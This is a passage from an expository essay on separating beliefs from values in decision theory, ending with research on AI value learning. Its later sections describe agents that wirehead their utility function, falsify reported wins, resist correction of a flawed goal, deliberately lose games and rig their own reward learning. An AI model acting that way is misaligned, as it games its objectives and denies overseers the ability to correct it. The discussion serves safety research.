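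The recommendation depends on units that nobody knows how to set. Dividing every value in the impartial theory by 100 doesn't change what that theory recommends, but the charity then scores 28 and the family about 36. If the units stay as they are, a theory with huge numbers can determine the decision even when the agent is nearly certain that the theory is false. Some moral views also provide no numbers, as when the Ten Commandments forbid coveting a neighbour's wife without putting a value on it.

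Makins traces all three problems to the same source. The rule uses the value that a theory assigns to an option, when it should use how much the agent would desire the option *supposing* the theory were true:

expected desirability of A = Σ d(A given T) P(T),

where T stands for each moral theory in turn and d(A given T) is the agent's desire for A on the supposition that T is true. All these desires belong to one person, so they can share a scale, and she can form them even about theories without numbers. Suppose that if the impartial theory were true, the lottery winner would desire giving to the charity to degree 50 and giving to her family to degree 30. If the family theory were true, she would desire them to degrees 20 and 60. The charity then scores 32 and the family 48.

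She has let morality influence her without letting it decide everything. Makins thinks this is rational, because instrumental rationality, which is about finding the best means to one's ends, does not require any particular degree of devotion to morality. She may still deserve moral criticism. If a moral theory assigns an option enormous value, that value can dominate her decision only if she would care correspondingly much, supposing the theory were true.

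Bradley objects to comparing desires across different suppositions because he thinks of a supposition as a standpoint for evaluating things. Makins answers that such comparisons are ordinary. People can say that they would like going to the beach more if it were sunny than if it rained. Makins may not need to compare overall levels of desire, though. If each supposition resets the zero point, d(A given T) changes by the same amount for every option A under a given theory T, so the options keep their order in the final totals. The lottery winner only has to compare differences, such as the 20 points by which she would favour the charity under one theory and the 40 by which she would favour her family under the other.

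The proposal remains Humean unless one adds a further claim about motivation. On what Makins calls strong motivational internalism, anyone who judges an action right has an overriding motive to do it. Then the agent's desires on the supposition of a theory would have to follow that theory's demands, and theories with enormous stakes could dominate her decisions again. A weaker internalism, on which moral judgments always provide *some* motivation, allows the lottery winner's compromise.

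Makins's agent can learn about morality while her values stay constant, in the sense that what she would want under each moral theory doesn't change. An argument for the impartial theory might raise her credence in it from 0.4 to 0.8. The charity's score would then rise to 44 and the family's would fall to 36, so she would give the money to the charity instead.

### Fixed rules and fixed aims

The indexical version of Desire-as-Belief offers no such assurance. These works seem to imply a consequence for insulation that none of them states. If what "good" refers to depends on the agent's state of mind, she can follow the same rule of desire all her life and still change her aims completely.

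If the patient always desires an outcome to the degree that she believes it good, and by "good" she means whatever she approves of, she still follows this rule after taking the pill that makes people delighted to be ill. She believed that harm was bad and wanted to avoid it before she took the pill, and now she believes that it is good and wants it. Both beliefs were true when she held them, because each was about what she approved of at the time. If "good" had meant the same thing before and after, she would have broken the rule unless the pill had also changed her beliefs about goodness.

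Some shifts in "good" do not pose this danger. When Bradley and Stefánsson move the zero point, the numbers for every outcome change by the same amount, so the agent ranks complete outcomes as she did before. The pill, however, reverses the ranking. Checking that an agent wants what she calls good would therefore not show whether her aims had changed. One would have to compare how she ranks complete outcomes, and how strongly she prefers one to another, before and after she learns something.

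## Can beliefs and values be told apart from preferences alone?

The patient's refusal of the drug could reflect either a low credence in a cure or a strong dread of harm. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, knowing how she ranks every prospect she can think of reduces the ambiguity, but even a complete and perfectly rational ranking usually fits many combinations of beliefs and values.

### From a ranking to numbers

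Bolker's *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) stated the theorem that derives credences and desirabilities from preferences in Jeffrey's theory. Broome's *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990) explains the theorem's axioms. The agent ranks propositions, leaving out only the impossible one. If she ranks A and B, she also ranks "not A" and "A or B", and she can always divide a proposition into more specific ones.

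Her ranking must meet four conditions. The ordering axiom requires that she can compare any two propositions, and that she prefers A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity, a technical condition, rules out sudden jumps in the ranking as a proposition grows or shrinks by ever smaller amounts.

Averaging applies to any two propositions, A and B, that cannot both be true. If an agent prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she must also be indifferent between either of them and "A or B". *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which compares Jeffrey's theory with its main rival, gives the example of someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty. This person should rank visiting "one or the other" below visiting the first and above visiting the second.

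The remaining axiom, impartiality, brings in probability. Suppose A and B are each worth 4, while C is worth 0 and has credence 0.2. If A also has credence 0.2, "A or C" is worth 2. If B has credence only 0.1, "B or C" is worth about 1.3, because C has more weight in the average. So if the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", A and B must be equally probable. Impartiality requires this test to have the same result for any proposition in place of C that is incompatible with A and B and differs from them in desirability.

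Broome finds the impartiality axiom unsatisfactory in one respect, because its test makes sense only to someone who already thinks that the value of "A or C" is a probability-weighted average, which the axioms are supposed to establish. In notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) compared impartiality in *The Logic of Decision* to Euclid's parallel postulate and called it a thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles. He explained that without impartiality, an averaging ranking still has a numerical representation, but generally not one built from a single probability and a single measure of value.

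If the ranking meets all four conditions, there is a probability P and a second quantity N such that the agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when

N(A) / P(A) ≥ N(B) / P(B).

P and N are both additive over incompatible propositions, though N can be negative. The desirability V(A) is the ratio N(A) / P(A), so N(A) is desirability multiplied by credence. V obeys Jeffrey's averaging formula.

### One ranking, many minds

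Bolker's uniqueness theorem says which other pairs fit the same ranking. P′ and N′ do so exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

N′ = aN + bP and P′ = cN + dP,

where ad − bc > 0, cN(T) + d = 1, and cN(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every A that the agent ranks. The first condition keeps the ranking the right way up, the second gives the tautology a probability of 1, and the third keeps every probability positive. Desirability then changes to

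V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d).

This is a fractional linear transformation. Changing a and b only stretches or shifts the value scale. A nonzero c also changes the credences.

If both descriptions put the tautology at 0, then b = 0 and d = 1. Setting a = 1 to fix the unit leaves

P′(X) = P(X)(1 + cV(X)) and V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + cV(X)),

where 1 + cV(X) must be positive for every X. Multiplying the two shows that credence times desirability is the same in both descriptions. Since V′ also rises whenever V rises, the ranking cannot change.

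This example applies these formulas but does not come from Bolker or Broome. A woman gives rain and dry weather a credence of 1/2 each and values them at −1 and +1. A friend may also visit, which would raise the value of either kind of day by 1. With c = 1/2, the formulas turn this "balanced" description into a "tilted" one.

| Proposition | Credence, balanced | Value, balanced | Credence, tilted | Value, tilted |
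|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, friend visits | 1/4 | −1/2 | 3/16 | −2/3 |
| Rain, no visit | 1/4 | −3/2 | 1/16 | −6 |
| Dry, friend visits | 1/4 | 3/2 | 7/16 | 6/7 |
| Dry, no visit | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 2/5 |
| Rain | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |
| Dry | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Friend visits | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 2/5 |

(The four specific possibilities can be divided further, but suppose that the woman doesn't care about anything finer.)

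In the tilted description, she is fairly confident that the day will be dry and hates rain much more than she likes dry weather. In the balanced description, she has no idea whether it will rain and dislikes rain as much as she likes dry weather. Both descriptions produce the same ranking of all the propositions, including the tie between a visit and a dry day without a visit.

The descriptions also differ on whether the weather is evidence about the visit. The two are independent in the balanced description, but in the tilted one a visit has a probability of 3/4 if it rains and 7/12 if it doesn't. The balanced description values a visit at 1 point in any weather. The tilted one values it at 16/3 points if it rains and 16/35 if it doesn't, so she appears to care almost twelve times as much about company when it rains.

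The ambiguity is limited because 1 + cV(X) must stay positive. Values in the balanced description run from −3/2 to 3/2, so c must lie between −2/3 and 2/3, and the observer can conclude that her credence in rain is between 1/6 and 5/6. The observer can also know some credences exactly. Any proposition that she ranks level with the tautology has V(X) = 0, so its probability is the same in every description. For example, the proposition that the friend visits if and only if it rains has a credence of 1/2 in both descriptions. The outcome of a coin toss that she doesn't care about would also have a fixed credence. More generally, the ratio of two credences is fixed whenever the two propositions are equally desirable, which is the case the impartiality test covers. Her preferences leave open only how probable better propositions are relative to worse ones.

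### Does watching the agent learn help?

The same example shows that evidence doesn't separate beliefs from values as long as both descriptions use the standard rules, even though learning is supposed to change beliefs and leave basic values alone.

Suppose the woman learns for certain that the day will be dry. On a fixed scale, the desirability of X after learning E is the earlier desirability of "X and E". The balanced and tilted descriptions ranked all such conjunctions alike before the news, so they rank every X alike afterwards. In the balanced description, her credence in a visit is now 1/2, and a dry day is worth 3/2 if the friend comes and 1/2 if not. In the tilted one, her credence is 7/12 and the values are 6/7 and 2/5. She wants the visit in both. If we reset each description's zero point to the new expectation, the same kind of formula still connects them, but c becomes c / (1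 + cV(E)), which here is 1/3. More evidence would change c again but never make it 0.

When the evidence is uncertain, the two descriptions still give the same preferences if the evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor in both. Suppose that dark clouds raise the woman's credence in rain from 1/2 to 0.6 in the balanced description. Her odds of rain go from 1:1 to 3:2, so the clouds multiply them by 1.5. In the tilted description, the same factor takes her odds from 1:3 to 1:2, which is a credence of 1/3. The preferences still agree. For example, her expectation for the day is now −0.2 in the balanced description and −2/9 in the tilted one, and in each it is higher than the value of a rainy day with a visit.

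If the observer instead set the tilted credence to 0.6 as well, the expectation would fall to about −0.93, which is worse than a rainy day with a visit at −2/3, so he would predict the wrong preference. The evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor in both descriptions, but the resulting credences differ.

That agreement covers only the alternatives that the evidence directly affects. If she learns that the friend will visit, her credence in rain stays at 1/2 in the balanced description but rises from 1/4 to 3/10 in the tilted one, where visits are evidence of rain. Both descriptions still give her the same preferences. So the effect of learning on preferences is fixed, even though the initial division into beliefs and values is not.

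An observer can therefore test whether an agent's values stayed constant without knowing what they were. If she learned E for certain and nothing else changed, she should now prefer A to B if and only if she earlier preferred "A and E" to "B and E". The patient passes if, before her blood test, she already preferred "I carry the marker and refuse the drug" to "I carry the marker and take it". If she had earlier preferred taking the drug even with the marker, learning about the marker cannot explain her refusal. The observer has to know what she learned and how she ranked the conjunctions beforehand, but doesn't have to choose between the balanced and tilted descriptions.

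### Propositions as arrows

The theorem is easier to see in a diagram where each proposition is an arrow from the origin, with P as its horizontal coordinate and N as its vertical one. The arrow's slope, N divided by P, is the proposition's desirability, so a greater slope represents a better prospect. When A and B are incompatible, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of their arrows, found by placing the arrow for B at the tip of the arrow for A. The sum of two arrows always points in a direction between them, which explains the averaging axiom.

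In the balanced description, the arrow for rain ends at (1/2, −1/2) and the arrow for dry weather at (1/2, 1/2). They add up to the arrow for the tautology, which ends at (1, 0). Moving each tip sideways by half its height gives the tilted description. Rain moves left to (1/4, −1/2), dry weather moves right to (3/4, 1/2), and the tautology stays where it is. The slopes for rain and dry weather change from −1 and 1 to −2 and 2/3, but the order of the arrows by slope stays the same.

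Preferences determine only the order of the slopes and how the arrows add up. Stretching, slanting or rotating the whole diagram preserves both, as long as the result is not a mirror image and every arrow still points to the right. An arrow that did not point to the right would have zero or negative probability. In this picture, probability is just one of the directions in which one could have drawn the horizontal axis.

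That conclusion is too strong if we can find out what the woman believes in some other way. She might say that rain is as likely as not. She might have kept a record of a thousand similar mornings, half of them followed by rain, in which case the tilted description would imply that she misjudges evidence she knows well. Beliefs, unlike her liking for dry weather, are supposed to fit the evidence.

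Representation theorems don't show that preferences are more basic than beliefs. As a reader commented on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, one can instead take the laws of probability and Jeffrey's averaging formula as axioms and derive preferences from credences and desirabilities. The balanced and tilted descriptions are then different states of mind that happen to produce the same preferences. Someone who thinks credences and desirabilities are only a convenient summary of preferences will reply that there is nothing further to discover. The mathematics is compatible with both views. It does show that preferences among these propositions are not enough to tell the two descriptions apart, which matters most when an observer has no other evidence.

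### Extra evidence and its price

One way to rule out the tilted description is to suppose that desirability has no upper or lower limit. If the woman also assigns desirabilities of −1,000 and +1,000 to some very remote possibilities, c must lie between −0.001 and 0.001 to keep 1 + cV(X) positive. Her credence in rain must then be within about 0.0005 of 1/2. If desirability is unlimited in both directions, c must be exactly 0, and her credences are unique.

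A scale that is unlimited in only one direction isn't enough. If values have a lower limit but no upper limit, a positive c can turn them into a bounded scale. With c = 1/2, for example, nothing can be worth more than 2. Broome observes that, for the same reason, an unlimited scale need not mean that anything is extremely desirable. He also finds it unclear what feature of a person's preferences would make her scale unlimited in both directions. Jeffrey gave a mathematical criterion, but Broome calls it "intuitively opaque".

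Many other decision theories forbid unlimited values because of the St. Petersburg paradox, a coin-tossing game in which the prize can grow without limit and the expected value is infinite. To construct such a game, one must attach prizes to probabilities at will. Jeffrey's theory doesn't allow this, because the agent's own beliefs fix the probability of each proposition.

A less demanding method is to ask about confidence directly. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* starts with two relations, preferring one thing to another and being more confident of one thing than of another. If both relations meet certain conditions, only one probability function fits both. In the rain example, a single answer is enough to determine c. If the woman is equally confident of rain and dry weather, (1 − c)/2 must equal (1 + c)/2, so c is 0.

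The drawback of this approach is that preferences alone are no longer enough to tell beliefs and values apart. This is a minor drawback for anyone who thinks that confidence is a real state of mind, but the observer now needs a way to detect confidence that doesn't rely on what the agent chooses. If he relies on her word, he has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind.

### Preferences about "if"

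Bradley keeps to preferences but lets the agent rank more things, including conditionals such as "if it rains, my friend will visit". In his unified theory, the desirability of "if A, then B" is

P(A) × (V(A and B) − V(A)),

with the tautology at 0. The conditional makes a difference only if A is true, so its value is the improvement that B would bring given A, multiplied by the probability of A.

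This formula distinguishes the two descriptions of the woman. In the balanced one, "if it rains, my friend will visit" is worth 1/2 × (−1/2 + 1) = 1/4, and "if it is dry, my friend will visit" is also worth 1/2 × (3/2 − 1) = 1/4. In the tilted one, the first conditional is worth 1/4 × (−2/3 + 2) = 1/3 and the second is worth 3/4 × (6/7 − 2/3) = 1/7. An observer who asks which conditional she would rather have true can therefore rule out at least one description. Bradley proves that preferences over a rich enough set of conditionals determine credences uniquely and desirabilities up to the choice of a unit.

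The main idea comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose an agent doesn't care whether a proposition p is true, such as that a coin will land heads. If she is indifferent between "A if p, B if not p" and "B if p, A if not p", whatever A and B are, she must think p as likely as not. The value she places on "A if p, B if not p" is then halfway between the values she places on A and B, so such propositions can be used to measure her values.

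The theorem requires a large supply of these neutral propositions. For any small set of prospects, there must be neutral propositions that leave the agent's attitude to all of them unchanged. Bradley also assumes that any difference in desirability can be offset. However terrible A is and however good B is, some accompanying circumstance must make A exactly as desirable as B. He grants that this assumption is far from weak, but says its only role is to make the theorem easier to prove.

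Conditionals are more troublesome because Bradley wants the credence in "if A, then B" to equal the credence in B given A, and Lewis's 1976 result rules this out if conditionals are ordinary propositions. Bradley therefore gives up the assumption that conditionals obey the ordinary logic of propositions. He thinks the way people reason with "if" supports this choice, though many philosophers would rather give up the equality. His theory also moves further from observable behaviour, because he accepts that choices reflect attitudes to conditionals only indirectly. For example, a person can't normally choose to make it true that a friend will come if it rains.

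### Savage's gambles

Economists more often use Savage's 1954 theory. It separates states of the world, which the agent cannot control, from consequences, which she cares about. An act, such as buying a lottery ticket, assigns a consequence to each state. Savage used preferences among acts to derive what looks like a unique probability for every set of states.

He tested for equal probability by swapping prizes. A person chooses between a bet that pays $10 if it rains and nothing if it is dry, and one that pays $10 if it is dry and nothing if it rains. If she is indifferent, she must think rain and dry weather equally likely. Unlike Jeffrey's test, this one doesn't need the two events to be equally desirable, because either prize can be attached to either event.

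Savage's agents must, however, rank every way of assigning consequences to states. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Bolker objected that it is unreasonable to ask people for preferences about things they think cannot happen. Jeffrey thought the main virtue of his own theory was that it needed no such gambles. Savage's agents also have no credences about what they will do, because his theory doesn't assign probabilities to acts.

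Broome questions whether beliefs and values can be separated. One of Savage's own examples of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. But a swimmer might get cramp and drown, so how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks cramp and drowning are. Perhaps only whole possible worlds avoid this problem. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) instead treat each state as already including its consequence, and derive consequences from the agent's ranking of events rather than assuming them.

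Even if Savage's gambles are acceptable, they fix credences only on the assumption that utility is state-independent, meaning that each consequence is worth the same in every state. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, shows how much depends on this. Take any positive number g(s) for each state s, within fixed limits, and let E(g) be the average of these numbers, weighted by the original probabilities. Then replace the probability P(s) and the utility u(x) of each consequence x by

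P′(s) = P(s)g(s) / E(g) and u′(x, s) = u(x) / g(s).

If a state's probability is multiplied by g and the value of everything that happens in it is divided by g, the two changes cancel out, apart from the constant E(g), so the ranking of acts stays the same. Suppose g is 1/2 for rain and 3/2 for dry weather. Credences of 1/2 and 1/2 then become 1/4 and 3/4, and every prize is worth twice as much as before in rain and two thirds as much as before in dry weather. The person who was indifferent between the two $10 bets is still indifferent, although she now thinks dry weather is three times as likely as rain.

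The ambiguity here is greater than in Jeffrey's theory, where a single number c accounted for all of it. Karni's formula has a separate multiplier for each state, so an observer can choose multipliers that give rain any credence between 0 and 1. The assumption of state independence removes this ambiguity, but Karni argues that no choice could show the assumption to be true. For example, someone who buys a lot of health insurance may expect to fall ill, or may expect to need money more if she falls ill.

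In *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) represent preferences by a single function of states and prizes, which mixes probability and utility. For an agent who can compare every option, the assumption of state independence holds exactly when states and prizes are stochastically independent, so the function is a product of one factor for the state and another for the prize. Savage's separation of belief from value is a special case that does not cover agents whose needs vary with their circumstances.

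Attributing the wrong mixture can have practical consequences. Karni mentions work on insurance for customers whose own behaviour affects the risk. An insurer can describe a customer's present preferences perfectly and still be wrong about how they will change with new information. The insurer may then offer a policy that the customer is willing to buy but that gives him the wrong incentives. In the dark clouds example, an observer can make this kind of mistake by starting with the tilted description and then copying the credence of 0.6, which leads him to predict the wrong preference.

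Karni's solution is to observe more complicated plans. His agents choose actions, such as a diet, that influence effects, such as a heart attack, and they also place bets on those effects. Before choosing, they may receive information, such as a cholesterol reading. An observer can look for bets whose payoffs exactly compensate for how good or bad each effect is in itself. If such bets exist and the agent's choices satisfy Karni's axioms, those choices determine a unique set of credences, even if money is worth more to her when she is ill.

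Under one of those axioms, how strongly the agent prefers one payoff to another, given an effect, does not depend on what she has learned or done. Karni's rationale is that new information changes preferences through beliefs rather than tastes. His method identifies beliefs by assuming that values are insulated from learning, so it cannot independently test whether they are.

### When the values are known

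An observer who knows what an agent values can infer much more about its beliefs from its choices. Someone who knows how the patient values a cure and harm can work out from her rating of the drug how likely she thinks a cure is. Designers of AI systems sometimes come close to this position, because they chose the score that the system learned to maximize.

Even then, behaviour may not reveal enough to predict what the system will do in new circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that chooses between two treatments, where blood pressure also affects the outcome. The system is competent, so it knows exactly how often each treatment occurs with each combination of blood pressure and outcome. An observer who knows these frequencies and the outcome the system seeks wants to predict which treatment it will choose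 for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that the system might have learned. The models agree on everything in the original setting, but with blood pressure fixed, one gives the treatments success rates of 1/5 and 4/5, while the other gives them 4/5 and 2/5. The system would choose differently depending on which model it had learned, and we can't tell which one that is from its past behaviour.

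They also derive limits on how far such models can differ. In some cases these are tight enough to prove that the system will not choose a particular option, which could be a useful guarantee if that option is dangerous. In the medical example, the limits rule out neither treatment. The data don't determine what the system believes would happen if someone intervened. This problem is separate from the trade-off between credence and value in the rain example, since the values here are known throughout.

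### Agents that make mistakes

All the methods so far assume that the agent chooses rationally. People forget things, plan badly and act on impulse, so an observer who wants to infer their values from their behaviour must also decide which choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot do this from behaviour alone.

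This model describes a person by a reward function, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so he can learn nothing more by watching her. He must work out which planner and reward function produced the behaviour.

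Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for every reward function and every pattern of behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward function. For example, a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour regardless. The patient who refuses the drug may want to be well and be choosing sensibly, or she may equally want to be ill and be very bad at getting what she wants. If an assistant tried to serve her without assuming anything about her rationality, then whatever it did, some reward function consistent with her behaviour would make its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

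Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Since these together generate the behaviour, their description cannot be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. But three absurd explanations are hardly any longer than that:

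- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is.
- She gets a reward for doing exactly what she does in each situation, and always takes the action with the greatest immediate reward.
- She gets a penalty for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the *least* immediate reward.

The third explanation reverses both parts of the second. If any planner and reward function fit the behaviour, so does the opposite planner paired with the opposite reward function, and reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person who imperfectly pursues her values from one who pursues the opposite values with the opposite errors.

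Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include a detailed account of human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to get such details right. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part as a conjecture, and it is less secure than the rest of their argument. Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to measure it, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation was the shortest. But the argument about opposite values still holds in any language that can express a reversal briefly.

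People still judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They call them "normative assumptions" and think a machine would need some too. A few might be enough, with data supplying the rest.

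Methods already in use rely on assumptions of this kind. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists infer rewards from sequences of choices. Both groups assume that people maximize expected reward. To explain why people in the same situation choose differently, economists add influences that the observer cannot see, while computer scientists often assume a preference for some randomness. Under particular versions of these assumptions, both groups derive the same formula, in which people are more likely to choose better options but never certain to. Rawat and Rust describe a model for Google Maps that learned travellers' preferences among routes from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16 to 24%. But several reward functions can still explain the same choices, and if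 people make systematic errors, a model that allows only for random ones may represent those errors as preferences.

Beliefs and values are particularly hard to tell apart in people who are still learning. A newcomer who takes a slow bus for her first month in a city may just not know about the fast one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who tries to infer the rewards of someone whose choices start out poor and improve. They consider learners whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy disappears over time, and learners who settle into choosing better options more often. They prove that the observer can recover the rewards to a guaranteed accuracy for some combinations of learner and inference method, but that no such guarantee is possible for others.

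## Can an agent learn what to value without steering the result?

Unlike an observer who only watches, an AI assistant that learns people's values while helping them also affects what they say and do, so it might influence the values it learns. The simplest safeguard is to fix the agent's values in advance and let it learn only facts.

### Fixed values

A utility function assigns a number to every possible course of events, just as basic values assign numbers to possible worlds. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its utility function from change, because it is more likely to reach its goal if its future versions pursue that goal too.

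Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, made this argument precise and found where it fails. In one version of their model, every action has two parts: a move in the world, and a choice of the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that returns 1, the maximum, whatever happens. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

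- An agent that scores each future step by the utility function it will have *then* uses the command. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the command guarantees it.
- An agent that scores the future by its *present* utility function, but predicts that it will go on playing as before, is indifferent. It may use the command by accident.
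- An agent that scores the future by its present utility function and also foresees how the change would affect its play refuses. A version of itself that got full marks for every move would have no reason to win.

If the patient took the pill that makes people delighted to be ill, and took it because she would be delighted afterwards, she would be in the same position as the agent that uses the command.

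Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent never makes a harmful change to itself if it anticipates the effects of such changes and judges them by its present utility function. If a possible successor would choose badly by that function after some observation the agent thinks possible, the agent keeps its present way of choosing, which would do at least as well after every observation and better after that one. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as adopting new code that finds the same moves faster. Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. The later proof covers agents however they break ties.

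Such an agent has constant values and no motive to steer them. But the theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would alter it, and a Mars rover could unknowingly damage its own computer by driving into a rock. The theorem also covers only the utility function, not the information that goes into it, so the chess agent might keep its goal but rewrite the chess program to report wins that never happened.

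A more serious problem arises if the designers chose the wrong utility function. They will want to correct it, and the agent will resist for the same reason it refused the command. Designers who expect to make mistakes might therefore prefer an agent that begins with uncertain values and learns better ones.

### Uncertain values

Suppose a child will become either a banker or a doctor, and thinks each is equally likely to be the right career for her. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if banking is right, becoming a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is right, and the wrong career is worth nothing. On average, banking scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and medicine scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If she judges her future by these averages, she won't want advice, since it could only move her from the option that scores 5 to the one that scores 0.5. Everitt and colleagues warn that, for similar reasons, an agent whose utility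 function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

The averages are the wrong standard, because if the advice is "doctor", banking will turn out to be worth nothing. The child can avoid the mistake by treating the right career as another fact about the world, as Lewis did when he included hypotheses about goodness in fully specific worlds. Good advice would then give her 10 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 5.5. That is better than the 5 she can expect from choosing banking without asking.

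This solution has its own weakness, because the child now judges her future by the values she will end up with. If her choices affect what those values are, she has a motive to adopt the ones that are easiest to satisfy.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent can learn what to value without steering the result. They represent an agent's life as a history, a finite sequence of actions and observations. A reward function says how good each complete history is. A learning process is any rule that assigns a probability, P(R given h), to each reward function R given a complete history h. The agent tries to score well by whichever reward function it ends up with.

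In the simplest form of their career example, the child asks one parent and accepts the answer. She gets 10 if she ends up with the banker's reward function and 1 if she ends up with the doctor's. Her learning rule is the same in each row of the table, and only her beliefs about her parents differ.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" if she asks her mother | Chance of "banker" if she asks her father | Learning process |
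|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment, which here means everything about how the world would respond to the agent's actions. The agent doesn't know which environment μ it is in, but its history gives it evidence:

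P(R given h) = Σ P(R given μ) P(μ given h).

The sum runs over the possible environments. When the parents agree, the child is either in an environment where both would say "banker" or in one where both would say "doctor". Which of the two she is in is an ordinary fact, which she can learn by asking either parent, and her choice of parent doesn't affect the answer.

A learning process is *unriggable* if no policy, or way of choosing actions, changes the reward function that the agent expects to end up with. Let E(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities given h. Unriggability requires that, from any point in the agent's life, the expected final value of E is the same for every policy. This makes E a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. If o is the next observation, then for every action a,

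E(h) = Σ P(o given h and a) E(h followed by a and o).

Honest forecasts work the same way. If a forecaster expected tomorrow's evidence to raise her credence in rain on average, she should already have raised it. An unriggable agent can still learn a lot, as the child does when her probability of banking jumps from 1/2 to 1 or 0, but the agent cannot arrange for the jump to be upward.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The expected probability of a reward function R under a policy is the average of the first formula over the histories that the policy might produce. Whatever the agent does, its future credence in each environment μ must on average equal its present credence, so the result is Σ P(R given μ) P(μ), which does not depend on the policy.

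The child with independent parents shows that a learning process can be impossible to rig and still be influenced. She has an even chance of either career whichever parent she asks, so she can't rig the process. But consider the environment in which her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor". If she asks her mother, she hears "banker" and becomes certain of banking. This environment is still possible at that point, so banking must be the right career in it. If she asks her father, the same reasoning makes medicine the right career in it. No assignment of reward functions to environments can satisfy both requirements. Her choice of parent therefore partly determines her values, even though she can't predict in which direction.

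### Why fixed odds are not enough

Influencing one's own values can be harmful even when one can't predict the direction of the change. Armstrong and colleagues give an example from chess. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and normally the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that rewards it if the other side wins instead. With or without the switch, there is an even chance that it will want white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent presses the switch and then plays to lose.

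Unriggability does not rule this out because it constrains only the average reward function. The switch does not change that average, but it does change which reward function goes with which side of the board. An agent's expected values can therefore stay the same while the agent arranges to have each set of values in the circumstances where that set is easiest to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the agent the same expected reward function after every history, if one may enlarge the set of environments and mix the reward functions freely. For the child whose parents' answers are independent, the construction gives banking a weight of 3/2 and medicine −1/2 if both parents would say "banker", the reverse if both would say "doctor", and 1/2 each if they would disagree. If her mother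 says "banker", her father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the expected weights are (3/2 + 1/2) / 2 = 1 on banking and (−1/2 + 1/2) / 2 = 0 on medicine, as in the original process.

Uninfluenceability guarantees that facts outside the agent's control determine its values, but these may not be the facts its designers had in mind. Agents with the same expected reward functions behave in the same way, so the chess agent has an uninfluenceable counterpart that also presses the switch and plays to lose.

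More strangely, a riggable process can lead an agent to accept a certain loss by every reward function it might adopt, in order to adopt one that is easier to satisfy. Suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", and that asking her mother loses her 1 point by either reward function. Asking her father is then better by both, since a banker would get 10 points instead of 9 and a doctor would get 1 instead of 0. She asks her mother anyway, because she will then be a banker with 9 points instead of a doctor with 1.

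Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. A riggable process doesn't always lead to one, but every riggable process would make the best policy sacrificial if its reward functions were replaced with certain others and the agent's history still selected among them in the same way.

### Asking what would have happened

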